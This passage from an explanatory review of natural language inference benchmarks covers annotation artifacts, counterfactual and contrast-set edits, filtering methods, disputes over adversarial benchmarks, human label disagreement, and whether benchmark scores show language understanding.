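"The man" now occurs with all three labels, so a model can't use it to predict any of them. But "no" still occurs only in the contradiction. Editing the premise removes that clue too. The original hypothesis becomes an entailment if the man in the premise is "without glasses", and neutral if the premise doesn't mention glasses, so the hypothesis with "no" then occurs once with each label.

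When Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the original pairs, it scored more than 30 points lower on pairs with edited premises. Training on the original and edited pairs together improved its accuracy on all the test sets. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the combined data did little better than guessing. The premise edits partly guarantee that low score, because they pair the same hypothesis with every label. Clues could still remain in the combination of premise and hypothesis, as Feng and colleagues showed with altered versions of SNLI.

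Edits can also hide evidence that a model ought to use. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses this with a simple model in which each example is a list of features, *x*, and an edit adds a list of changes, *z*:

(*x*, label +1) → (*x* + *z*, label −1)

An ideal edit changes the features that determine the label and leaves the spurious ones alone. A feature that an edit leaves unchanged has the same value under both labels, so it predicts neither. This is the goal for spurious features, but it also happens to relevant features that the workers didn't edit. Suppose they turned entailments into contradictions only by changing numbers. A model trained on these pairs would learn that numbers matter, but would get no evidence from the edits that being in Mexico excludes being in Peru.

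In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) used small edits to test models instead of training them. A contrast set consists of slightly altered versions of one test example, usually with a different correct answer. They recommended that the experts who create a dataset also write its contrast sets, before publication and without checking how a model responds to each edit. For many of the datasets they tried, producing around 1,000 examples took about a week of one person's work.

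A model counts as consistent on a contrast set only if it answers every version correctly. A model that always answered "contradiction" after seeing "no" would get the original example about the man's glasses right, but would fail the set with edited premises. Across ten datasets for tasks such as reading comprehension and sentiment analysis, models did up to 25% worse on contrast sets than on the original tests. Gardner and colleagues acknowledged that a contrast set can show that a model has learned a wrong rule but can't confirm that it has learned the right one, because nobody can write every possible variation. RoBERTa scored 73% on a similar test for NLI, Srikanth and Rudinger's edited SNLI premises.

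### Deleting examples that are too easy

Filtering can run automatically on an existing dataset, while editing requires people to rewrite every example. The best-known filtering method is AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a dataset of pronoun puzzles. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of about 53,000 puzzles, discarded those puzzles, and used the model to turn each remaining one into a list of numbers. They then trained simple classifiers on these numbers to identify the puzzles to delete.

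*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), which applied AFLite to questions about the order of events, describes this last step in detail. The researchers trained a simple classifier on a random part of the data, used it to label the rest, and repeated this 20 times with different random parts. The score of an example *e* is

score(*e*) = (number of correct predictions for *e*) / (number of predictions for *e*)

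They deleted every example with a score above 0.8. For instance, they would delete an example that the classifiers labelled correctly 12 times out of 14, a score of 0.86, but keep one labelled correctly 10 times out of 14, a score of 0.71.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) presents AFLite as having an advantage over methods that target only the known clues in NLI data, because nobody has to name a clue in advance. But AFLite's scores don't show whether an example is easy because of a clue or because it uses a common, valid inference.

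Training-dynamics maps, which Swabha Swayamdipta and colleagues proposed in 2020, sort examples by how a model learns them. After each pass through the training data, the researcher records the probability the model gives to each example's correct label. The average of an example's probabilities shows how easy it is for the model, and their standard deviation shows how much they change between passes. The researcher can then train a model on the examples whose probabilities vary most. As with AFLite, an example can be easy because the inference is simple or because it contains an annotation artifact.

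Deleting examples can also create new clues, as Gururangan and colleagues had warned in 2018. If the contradictions that contain "no" are removed, for example, the word becomes a sign of the other labels. Gururangan and colleagues thought it might be better to balance clues across the labels, or to have a program warn writers when they overused a familiar pattern. Liu and colleagues later reported that removing clue patterns from the training data could reduce a model's bias, but only if the examples to drop were chosen in a suitable way.

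### Changing the writing task

In 2020, Samuel Bowman, who had helped create SNLI and MultiNLI, worked on two studies of whether a different task would prevent the clues. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues compared MultiNLI's task with four alternatives. Nineteen professional annotators produced 8,500 training examples with each task. The researchers measured hypothesis-only accuracy and how much training a model on the data first helped it learn the tasks in SuperGLUE.

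| What the annotators did | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | SuperGLUE average: RoBERTa | SuperGLUE average: XLNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrote three hypotheses for a sentence, as for MultiNLI | 57.9 | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| Wrote three hypotheses for a whole paragraph | 48.3 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| Edited copies of the premise | 40.4 | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| Edited copies of a sentence similar to the premise | 45.1 | 70.3 | 67.2 |
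| Wrote hypotheses that fit one premise but not a similar one (two labels) | 56.9 | 69.2 | 66.3 |
| No NLI training | | 67.3 | 62.7 |

Editing the premise removed most of the clues. The 56.9% is also low, since chance is about 50% with two labels. But all four alternatives produced less useful training data than the original task. Bowman and colleagues suggested that letting annotators write freely encourages creativity that helps models learn, and that the clues are a tolerable side effect.

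The differences in usefulness are less certain than those in hypothesis-only accuracy. With XLNet, the original task was ahead by only 0.4 to 1.4 points. With RoBERTa, more than half of the original task's lead over the paragraph task came from one very small set of pronoun puzzles. These results also concern only training data, and Bowman and colleagues thought the alternatives might still be better for test sets, where a shortcut does more harm because it inflates the score.

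They also found that 8,500 examples from ANLI's training set helped slightly less than 8,500 from MultiNLI (70.5 and 71.0 with RoBERTa). This is weak evidence about adversarial writing, because only about 15% of the ANLI sample came from ANLI's writers. They drew it from a combined set of 1.1 million examples that also includes SNLI and MultiNLI.

Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, tried collecting sentence pairs without having crowdworkers write any. They automatically matched similar sentences from news articles or Wikipedia, or paired an English sentence with a machine translation of its foreign-language counterpart. Crowdworkers only labeled the pairs. The same budget bought about twice as many examples this way as it did with the writing task.

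The paired sentences contained fewer words that gave away the label, but the overlap between premise and hypothesis was a stronger clue. In the news pairs, the two sentences shared 47% of their distinct words for entailment and 22% for contradiction, compared with 24% and 18% when workers wrote the hypotheses. Workers also disagreed more about the labels of the paired sentences. RoBERTa averaged 52.8% on nine NLI test sets after training on the news pairs, and 56.6% after training on half as many written examples. On Wikipedia, the two methods were about equal (53.8% and 53.6%), but the translated pairs gave only 48.7%. Vania and colleagues concluded that having workers write hypotheses was still the best known option.

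### Examples written by language models

*WANLI* (2022) used GPT-3 to help write the examples and asked crowdworkers to revise and evaluate them instead of writing their own from scratch. This should weaken the habits that come from having to invent three sentences quickly. When Elazar and colleagues swapped the premises, models trained on WANLI kept their original answers far less often than models trained on MultiNLI.

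Without such revision, LLMs can leave stronger clues than people do. Proebsting and Poliak had three LLMs write hypotheses by following SNLI's instructions. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses scored 86% to 96% on the LLMs' hypotheses and 72% on those people had written for the same premises. Mistral often wrote "may" or "could" when asked for a sentence that might be true, and 98% of its hypotheses with either word were neutral.

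The hypotheses written by language models contained some of the same clues as those written by people. A BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on SNLI itself. Careless labelling did not explain the GPT-4 result, since Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 examples from each source and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels and 93% of SNLI's. They agreed with only 77% of the labels from a fourth model, PaLM 2, and left it out of the later analysis.

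The newest evidence suggests that better instructions can remove the best-known clues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick write some of the hypotheses for their new examples of late 2026 under instructions that ruled out these clues. The hypothesis-only classifier did little better than chance on these hypotheses, and none of the contradictions among them contains a negation word, compared with 39% of those written in MultiNLI's style. However, they had trained the classifier on MultiNLI, so it could detect only clues that also occur there. The new instructions may have introduced different clues, and 148 examples are too few to train a classifier to detect them.

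### The dispute over adversarial benchmarks

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Bowman and Dahl argued that researchers should repair ordinary test sets instead of replacing them with adversarial ones like ANLI, and proposed four criteria for a good benchmark.

- **Validity.** A system that scores clearly higher should really be better at the task. The test must cover the full range of language and skills involved, and contain too few artifacts for a model to get near human scores by other means.
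- **Reliable labels.** Test examples should not have careless or debatable labels. Does "Ed ate a burrito" entail "Ed ate a sandwich"? Most Americans would say no, but some would disagree. On such examples, a model can beat individual people by learning which answer annotators usually choose.
- **Statistical power.** The test must be large or hard enough to detect real improvements.
- **Discouraging social bias.** A benchmark should not reward harmful stereotypes. Bowman and Dahl suggested attaching separate tests for particular biases, since no single definition of harmful bias would satisfy everyone.

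Statistical power becomes harder to achieve as models improve. Going from 80% to 81% removes a twentieth of a model's errors, and so does going from 98% to 98.1%. The number of examples needed to detect a difference *d* at accuracy *p* is roughly proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

This is 0.16/0.01² = 1,600 examples in the first case and 0.0196/0.001² = 19,600 in the second, about 12 times as many. Bowman and Dahl put the increase at two orders of magnitude. The exact factor depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes, but either increase would be expensive. Bowman and Dahl estimated that creating 500,000 NLI examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

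Bowman and Dahl objected to adversarial collection, which seems to avoid this expense by making the test harder. They argued that finding examples on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. If the target model already handles some kind of inference well, few examples of it will enter the test, even though it is part of the task. A new model can also score higher by making different mistakes, without making fewer, because the test is made up of the target model's mistakes. They concluded that a low score on such a test obscures the abilities researchers want to measure.

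ANLI's results support the second objection, since a comparison of two models on a single round mostly reflected which one the writers had targeted. BERT and RoBERTa were both trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, and RoBERTa scored 4 points higher on MultiNLI. On ANLI, it scored 48 points higher than BERT in round 1, where writers had to fool BERT, but 4 and 7 points lower in rounds 2 and 3, where they had to fool RoBERTa.

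Nie and colleagues had already made the case for adversarial collection in 2019. They pointed out that models were matching human performance on benchmarks sooner and sooner. This had taken around 15 years on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about 7 on ImageNet, a set of photos, but GLUE needed a harder successor soon after BERT appeared. With adversarial collection, researchers could always collect another round of examples against a stronger model. Writers would keep exposing a bias until training on their examples corrected it. Targeting a more varied group of models would also make the test depend less on any one model's mistakes. Researchers also overfit to fixed benchmarks, according to the documentation for DynaBench, a later platform for adversarial collection.

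Later results support part of this defence. In 2026, the smaller and larger versions of OLMo 3 scored within a point of each other on MultiNLI but ten points apart on ANLI. Neither version existed when the writers were trying to fool BERT and RoBERTa, so ANLI evidently measures some differences that MultiNLI does not, and these are not just quirks of the older models. However, ANLI's longer passages and need for outside knowledge may explain much of the ten-point gap, and a conventional test could include both.

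Bowman and Dahl agreed with the other side that ordinary benchmarks have artifacts and stop being useful. They recommended combining crowdsourced examples with expert additions such as contrast sets, and thought occasional competitions could be useful for measuring how hard each of several models is to fool. In ANLI, writers needed an average of 3.4 attempts per passage against BERT and 6.4 against RoBERTa, so RoBERTa may have been harder to fool. But the limit on attempts also rose from five to ten between the BERT and RoBERTa rounds. A fair comparison would need the same passages, writers and rules for every model.

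## From a benchmark score to a claim about understanding

To conclude from a high score that a model understands language, researchers have to make assumptions about the test and about understanding, even if the test is well built. The table sets out the steps of this argument for MultiNLI, with the evidence that weakens each one.

| Step in the argument | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- |
| The model labels the test examples about as well as people do | The human score comes from a small sample, and people disagree about some of the labels |
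| Labelling them that well requires inference from the premise | Classifiers without the premise beat guessing by a wide margin, and models keep much of their accuracy when the nouns are missing |
| A model that succeeds on the test will succeed on other examples of the task | High-scoring models fail on HANS, on one-word changes and on added phrases |
| A model that reliably draws the right inferences understands the sentences | No NLI experiment tests this, because it depends on what "understand" means |

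There is some evidence that MultiNLI doesn't require inference, but it is limited. The best hypothesis-only classifier in Elazar and colleagues' study reached 61.7%, which leaves 30 points of a 92% score unexplained. The evidence against generalizing from test scores to other examples is stronger, at least for BERT. It would matter even if MultiNLI's hypotheses contained no clues, because a test with hardly any reversed passives can't measure well how a model handles them.

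Hypothesis-only results remain relevant as new models appear, because they describe the dataset and so bear on the score of every model tested on it. Researchers have to repeat the HANS experiment for each new model, because a failure describes only the model that failed.

Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what it is said to measure. Bowman and Dahl similarly distinguished a task, the skill researchers care about, from a benchmark, the particular dataset and scoring rule that stand in for it. They saw no general way to prove that a benchmark measures its task faithfully. But if it does, a model that clearly improves on the benchmark should improve similarly on any other reasonable test of the same task in the same kind of language.

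MultiNLI seems to fail this check, since the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B beat GPT-4 on it but did much worse than GPT-4 on HANS. HANS consists of odd little sentences about lawyers and actors, which are arguably a different kind of language from MultiNLI's. That is a fair reason to discount the HANS result when predicting performance on ordinary text, but a weaker one when claiming that the model understands English, since the HANS sentences are English too.

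No source of examples guarantees a valid benchmark. NLI requires pairs of related sentences, which ordinary text rarely contains in a useful form. Experts can write them, but Bowman and Dahl worried that experts would favour the constructions that linguists already study. Crowdworkers avoid that problem but produce many repetitive, easy examples.

### Comparing models with people when people disagree

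By January 2022, the best GLUE entry averaged 91.3, above the human average of 87.1 that Nangia and Bowman had measured in 2019. The organisers of SuperGLUE had to reject most of the tasks researchers proposed, because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of crowdworkers. Some of SuperGLUE's human scores don't represent a typical person. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* notes that when the organisers measured human performance themselves, they admitted only workers who had done at least as well as the median in training.

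A comparison with people also assumes that each example has a correct label. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement about labels is just noise. They took 100 short pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and had 50 crowdworkers rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing unreliable workers and unusable pairs, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

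If people agree on the answer and differ only through carelessness, their ratings should form one cluster. The researchers set aside ten ratings per pair and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. One curve was enough for most pairs, but for 20% of all pairs a second curve had more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra curves generally helped predict the ratings set aside. People disagreed, for example, about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

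More context did not settle such disagreements. In another experiment, workers compared two single words, then two sentences containing them, then a paragraph and a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski called the experiment exploratory, and longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could explain some of the increase. But tiredness alone shouldn't split the ratings into separate clusters, and the evidence for such clusters was stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words.

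They also converted the slider ratings into the usual labels. The new majority label matched the original MultiNLI label on 71% of the pairs, while BERT, fine-tuned without those pairs, matched it on 82%. For SNLI, the figures were 79% and 89%. Most training pairs carry only the writer's own label, so BERT may have learned what the original workers tended to write for each label. That is a likelier explanation for its higher scores than BERT being better at NLI than a crowd of people. The conversion from slider positions may account for some of the crowd's mismatches, and 100 pairs per dataset is a small sample.

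*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset that keeps the three labels but has 100 new annotations for each of 1,599 MultiNLI and 1,514 SNLI development examples. The researchers chose examples on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. Workers had to pass a screening test, and the researchers kept checking them with easy examples hidden among the real ones.

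The new majority differed from the gold label on 32% of the MultiNLI examples and 25% of the SNLI ones. Some gold labels were clearly due to chance in which annotators voted. In one MultiNLI premise, a character sees Adrin's hands "cocking back a pair of dragon-hammered pistols", and the hypothesis is that Adrin is preparing to fire. The original vote was three to two for neutral, but 94 of the 100 new annotators chose entailment. Other examples have no clear answer. When an SNLI caption described someone gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise, annotators split 50 to 50 on whether the person was "falling to safety".

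The researchers then had another 100 people label 200 examples from each set and compared their majority votes with the predictions of the larger RoBERTa.

| Examples | Labeller | Agreement with the original gold label (%) | Agreement with the new majority (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiNLI | RoBERTa | 67.4 | 63.5 |
| MultiNLI | People (majority of 100) | 66 | 86 |
| SNLI | RoBERTa | 74.9 | 78.7 |
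| SNLI | People (majority of 100) | 77.5 | 94 |

On the MultiNLI examples, RoBERTa was slightly above the human score by the original labels and more than 22 points below it by the new ones. So whether a result is "above human" can depend on which five people labeled the example. The gap doesn't show that RoBERTa was worse than a typical person, because an individual would do worse than a majority of 100. Newer models might do better against the new labels, since all the models in the study date from 2020 or earlier.

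These examples are the most disputed part of MultiNLI, but they affect how to interpret the whole score. The changed labels make up about 5% of the matched development set. If the test set is similar, someone who always gave the answer most people favor would score at most about 95% on it. Turing NLR v5 beat the human panel on the test set by 0.6 points, which is much smaller than the share of doubtful labels.

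A model can even outscore people because people disagree with each other. Suppose 60% of people would label a certain kind of pair neutral and 40% would label it entailment. The majority of five random annotators is then neutral 68% of the time, so a model that always answers "neutral" scores 68% on these pairs. One person giving an honest opinion matches the gold label only 54% of the time, and a second panel of five matches it 57% of the time. The model scores higher because it predicts the usual label, while people, as Bowman and Dahl point out, report their own judgement.

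Both studies recommended scoring models on how well they predict the whole split of opinion. ChaosNLI does this with the Jensen-Shannon distance between the human proportions *p* and the model's probabilities *q*:

distance(*p*, *q*) = √( ½ KL(*p*, *m*) + ½ KL(*q*, *m*) )

Here *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, and KL(*p*, *m*) is the sum over the labels of *p* log(*p*/*m*). The distance is zero when the two sets of proportions are the same. On the MultiNLI examples, two separate groups of 100 people were 0.07 apart. RoBERTa was 0.31 from the human proportions, slightly farther than a model that gave every label one third (0.30). This poor result is hardly surprising, because RoBERTa had trained on single labels and its training didn't reward reproducing a split.

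### Whether a model can learn meaning from text

Even perfect labels and perfect scores would leave the last step of the argument open. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a model trained only on text has no way to learn meaning. By form they mean the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

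*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

Speakers use expressions to achieve communicative intents. Someone who says "Open the window!", for example, intends to get a listener to open a real window. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Text contains only expressions, so a model trained only on text gets too little information to learn which intents go with them.

Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers. The octopus has never seen the objects they write about, but it becomes very good at predicting their replies. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. It handles small talk well, but when the other speaker describes a new coconut catapult, it can only send something vague like "Cool idea, great job!" This passes because she supplies the meaning herself. When a bear attacks her and she asks how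 to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

Bender and Koller also cited HANS as evidence that BERT's MultiNLI performance depended on word matching. They wrote that BERT fell well below chance on HANS, but it did so only on the non-entailment half. Pairs in which all the hypothesis's words appear in the premise make up only 0.6% of MultiNLI's training data, so the strict heuristics that HANS tests can explain very little of an 84% score, though looser kinds of word matching may explain more. Bender and Koller's main argument doesn't depend on this evidence.

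Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepted the argument for anyone who defines meaning as a link to something outside language. But he objected that it doesn't help predict how well a model will do on text-only tasks. A translation system could build a detailed model of the world from text, use it to interpret every sentence, and still be working without meaning by this definition. The argument also settles little about models that learn from images or labels as well as text. BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI is arguably such a model, because people who understood the sentences labeled them.

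Bender and Koller did, however, predict that any system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. When they put the bear problem to GPT-2, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Language models now give sensible advice in such cases, so that example no longer shows something they can't do. But many of them were also trained on images or on people's ratings of their answers, which makes them poor tests of a claim about training on text alone.

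The other view is that understanding comes in degrees and shows in what a system can do. Bowman and Dahl used these terms to state their goal, which was machines that demonstrate a "comprehensive and reliable understanding" of everyday text within a particular task, kind of language and topic. On this view, a model could understand active sentences well and passive ones badly. One argument for the view is that we judge other people's understanding in much the same way. Someone who concluded from "The actor was paid by the judge" that the actor had paid the judge would have misunderstood the sentence.

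The main objection is that a system can give correct answers for the wrong reasons. In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rule books. Shortcuts raise a more modest version of the same worry, one that researchers can test by finding sentences on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

NLI results can change the mind of someone who judges understanding by behaviour. For that person, BERT's near-total failure on reversed passives is evidence that it doesn't understand the sentences, and GPT-4's much better results on HANS are evidence that GPT-4 does. Bender and Koller argue that a text-only model would not understand the sentences even if it scored 100%. The researchers who promoted NLI as a test of understanding mostly meant behaviour, so the findings about shortcuts are relevant to their claim.

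### Old failures cited as current ones

Bowman used "underclaiming" to mean suggesting that the best current models are less capable than they are. His main example is a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added distracting sentences to the passages in SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. The best model they studied fell from an F1 score of 81 to 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019, a small version of XLNet fell only from 89 to 69, which is still a large drop but half the earlier error on the altered passages. Later papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current deep learning systems.

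This mistake is easy to make because research lags behind the release of new models. Bowman looked at ten randomly chosen papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. Ten papers is a small sample, and researchers can have good reasons to study an old model, such as reproducing an earlier effect. But a reader who compares the newest models' successes with older models' failures will be misled. On one set of pronoun puzzles, BERT scored slightly below chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, scored 96%.

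He proposed that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or one like it. A summary of HANS that follows this rule would say that the smaller BERT of 2018, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, got 12% of the non-entailment cases right on a test built around word matching, and that GPT-4 later got 85%, instead of saying that "language models rely on word overlap." Researchers who follow the rule still can't assume that old problems have gone away, because the Llama 3.1 model scored only 39% on those cases in a 2026 study.

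Bowman called absolute scores meaningless as measures of capability on tests such as ANLI, whose examples all fooled a particular model. Even a careful annotator sometimes disagrees with the majority, and would score zero on a test made up only of those disagreements.

Bowman was worried about more than inaccurate citations. He argued that a company that can see its system working has little reason to trust critics who say the system understands nothing, even when they are right about the harm it does. He also thought that playing down progress would leave people unprepared for much more capable systems, including possibly catastrophic ones. He considered hype just as real a problem and wanted researchers to hold negative claims to the same standard of evidence as positive ones.

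### What a shortcut says about ability

When researchers find a shortcut in a test, it is tempting to conclude that the models that passed lack the ability. The discovery supports a weaker conclusion, which Bayes' rule makes clear:

odds after the score = odds before × P(high score | ability) / P(high score | no ability)

Suppose we think a model is equally likely to have or lack an ability, and that a model with the ability has a 95% chance of a high score. If a model without it has only a 5% chance, a high score raises our probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 95%. If a shortcut increases that 5% chance to 90%, the same score raises our probability only to 51%. Learning about the shortcut afterwards should therefore bring us back to roughly 50%, but it gives us no reason to go lower.

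Passing a test that a shortcut can solve thus neither proves nor disproves the ability. MultiNLI lies between the two cases in the example, because no simple shortcut in these studies comes close to 92%. A high score on it is good evidence that a model compares the two sentences, but much weaker evidence about the rule it uses.

Evidence about the ability has to come from examples where the shortcut and the correct rule give different answers, or where the shortcut is missing. For example, the LLMs in Talman and Chatzikiriakidis's study could use clues, but they also did well on new examples that lacked the best-known clues. Failures also need careful interpretation, since BERT learned to handle much of what it had got wrong on HANS once McCoy and colleagues added suitable training examples.

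### Artifacts in other benchmarks

Models also use shortcuts on benchmarks outside NLI. BERT did surprisingly well on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, in which a model chooses which of two statements connects a reason to a claim. According to Bender and Koller, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao then added negated versions of the examples, so that the words that had hinted at the answer were equally common with both labels, and BERT's accuracy fell to chance. This result is more damaging than any of those for MultiNLI, because BERT showed no remaining sign of ability once the clues were gone.

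Fact verification closely resembles NLI. A model receives a claim and some evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Dataset makers have to find or invent the insufficient evidence, and Qiu, Han and Huang (May 2026) showed in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* how much the choice of this evidence matters. They built several versions of SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, and changed only the insufficient evidence. It was a fixed placeholder in one version, and in others an unrelated passage or a passage that shared many words with the claim but didn't settle it.

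DeBERTa trained on the placeholder version had an F1 score of 1.000 for identifying insufficient evidence on a matching test, but 0.000 on related but inconclusive passages. RoBERTa and SciBERT, a BERT trained on scientific text, had the same scores in all five training runs for each model. The researchers also tested DeBERTa on 54 examples that two annotators had confirmed to be related but insufficient.

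| Insufficient evidence used in training | Share of the 54 examples recognised as insufficient (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed placeholder | 0 |
| Sentences from a predictable position in the document | 0 |
| Unrelated passages | 21.6 |
| Sentences from a cited document that don't settle the claim | 67.9 |
| Passages with many of the claim's words | 69.1 |
| A mixture of all five | 91.5 |

Training on placeholders teaches a model to detect missing evidence, which is a different skill from judging whether evidence is good enough. Qiu and colleagues deliberately chose the placeholder as an extreme case, so the fall from 1 to 0 is larger than most real datasets would cause. Unrelated passages are more realistic, but they also trained the wrong skill. The table covers only 54 examples, so its small differences mean little, though the large ones are clear.

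The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that can do the task from instructions alone. Before fine-tuning, it recognised 96.3% of the 54 examples, partly because it overused the "insufficient" label. After fine-tuning on placeholders, it recognised 1.1%, while its score on the matching test rose from 0.847 to 1.000. This loss would not have been visible from the matching test alone. As with the Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on MultiNLI, a poor result after fine-tuning doesn't show that the original model lacked the ability.

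### Saturated benchmarks and what scores predict

A different problem arises when the best models all get nearly the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text benchmarks. They compared the best score *s*₁ with the fifth best, *s*₅, on a test with *n* examples:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √( [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / √*n* )

saturation = exp(−*R*²)

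*R* is the gap between the two scores relative to its uncertainty. If the gap is tiny, the saturation index is close to 1. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated (an index of 0.7 or more), and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above.

The count depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. The usual formula divides by *n*, the number of test examples, but Akhtar and colleagues divided by √*n* to stop a few huge test sets from dominating. If two leading MultiNLI scores from January 2022, 92.6% and 92.1%, were the first and fifth best on a test of 10,000 examples, the index would be 0.98 (very high saturation) with their formula and 0.17 (low) with the usual one. When they compared the two versions, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category.

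Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, though the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit. Multiple-choice and open-ended tests were about equally saturated. Larger test sets were less saturated, partly because the formula gives the same gap more weight when *n* is larger.

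A benchmark may be saturated because models have mastered the task, because they have learned the benchmark's quirks, or because the examples they still get wrong have bad labels. The index doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it can be high even when all models do badly, as long as they do equally badly. MultiNLI's disputed labels suggest that bad labels are at least part of the reason for its saturation.

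Researchers can also ask whether a score predicts anything outside the test. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans call this criterion validity. In August 2026 they tested it for four commonsense benchmarks, including WinoGrande. They ran 23 open-weight models from six families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on the original benchmarks and on repaired versions. They compared how the models ranked on these with how they ranked on eight other tasks that should need common sense, such as recognising sarcasm or an indirect request.

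The commonsense scores consistently improved prediction on two of the eight tasks: False Beliefs, about what a person wrongly thinks is true, and TRIP, about the physical consequences of actions. The researchers fitted a formula to five model families and tested its predictions on the sixth. They measured the result with *R*², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than guessing the average. Adding commonsense scores to model size and general benchmark scores raised *R*² for accuracy from −0.28 to 0.48 on False Beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 on TRIP. The gain was smaller but fairly consistent on a third task, about what a sentence presupposes. For sarcasm and for a test of speakers' emotions, prediction stayed worse than guessing the average.

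Repairing the benchmarks did not make them better predictors of performance elsewhere. Most repaired versions ranked the models much as the originals had. The exception was a paraphrased version of WinoGrande, whose correlation with False Beliefs was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for the original. Removing a known flaw may still be worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee a more predictive score.

Some of the failures to predict may be due to the small size of the other tasks, which had between 31 and about 200 examples. On a test with 31 examples, one model's score is uncertain by up to 18 points either way, which would hide all but a strong relationship. The successful predictions are also hard to interpret. Once Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, family and general benchmark scores, none of the individual correlations remained statistically significant, and a set of mathematics and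 logic questions also predicted results on False Beliefs. The commonsense benchmarks may predict that task partly because better models tend to do better at everything.
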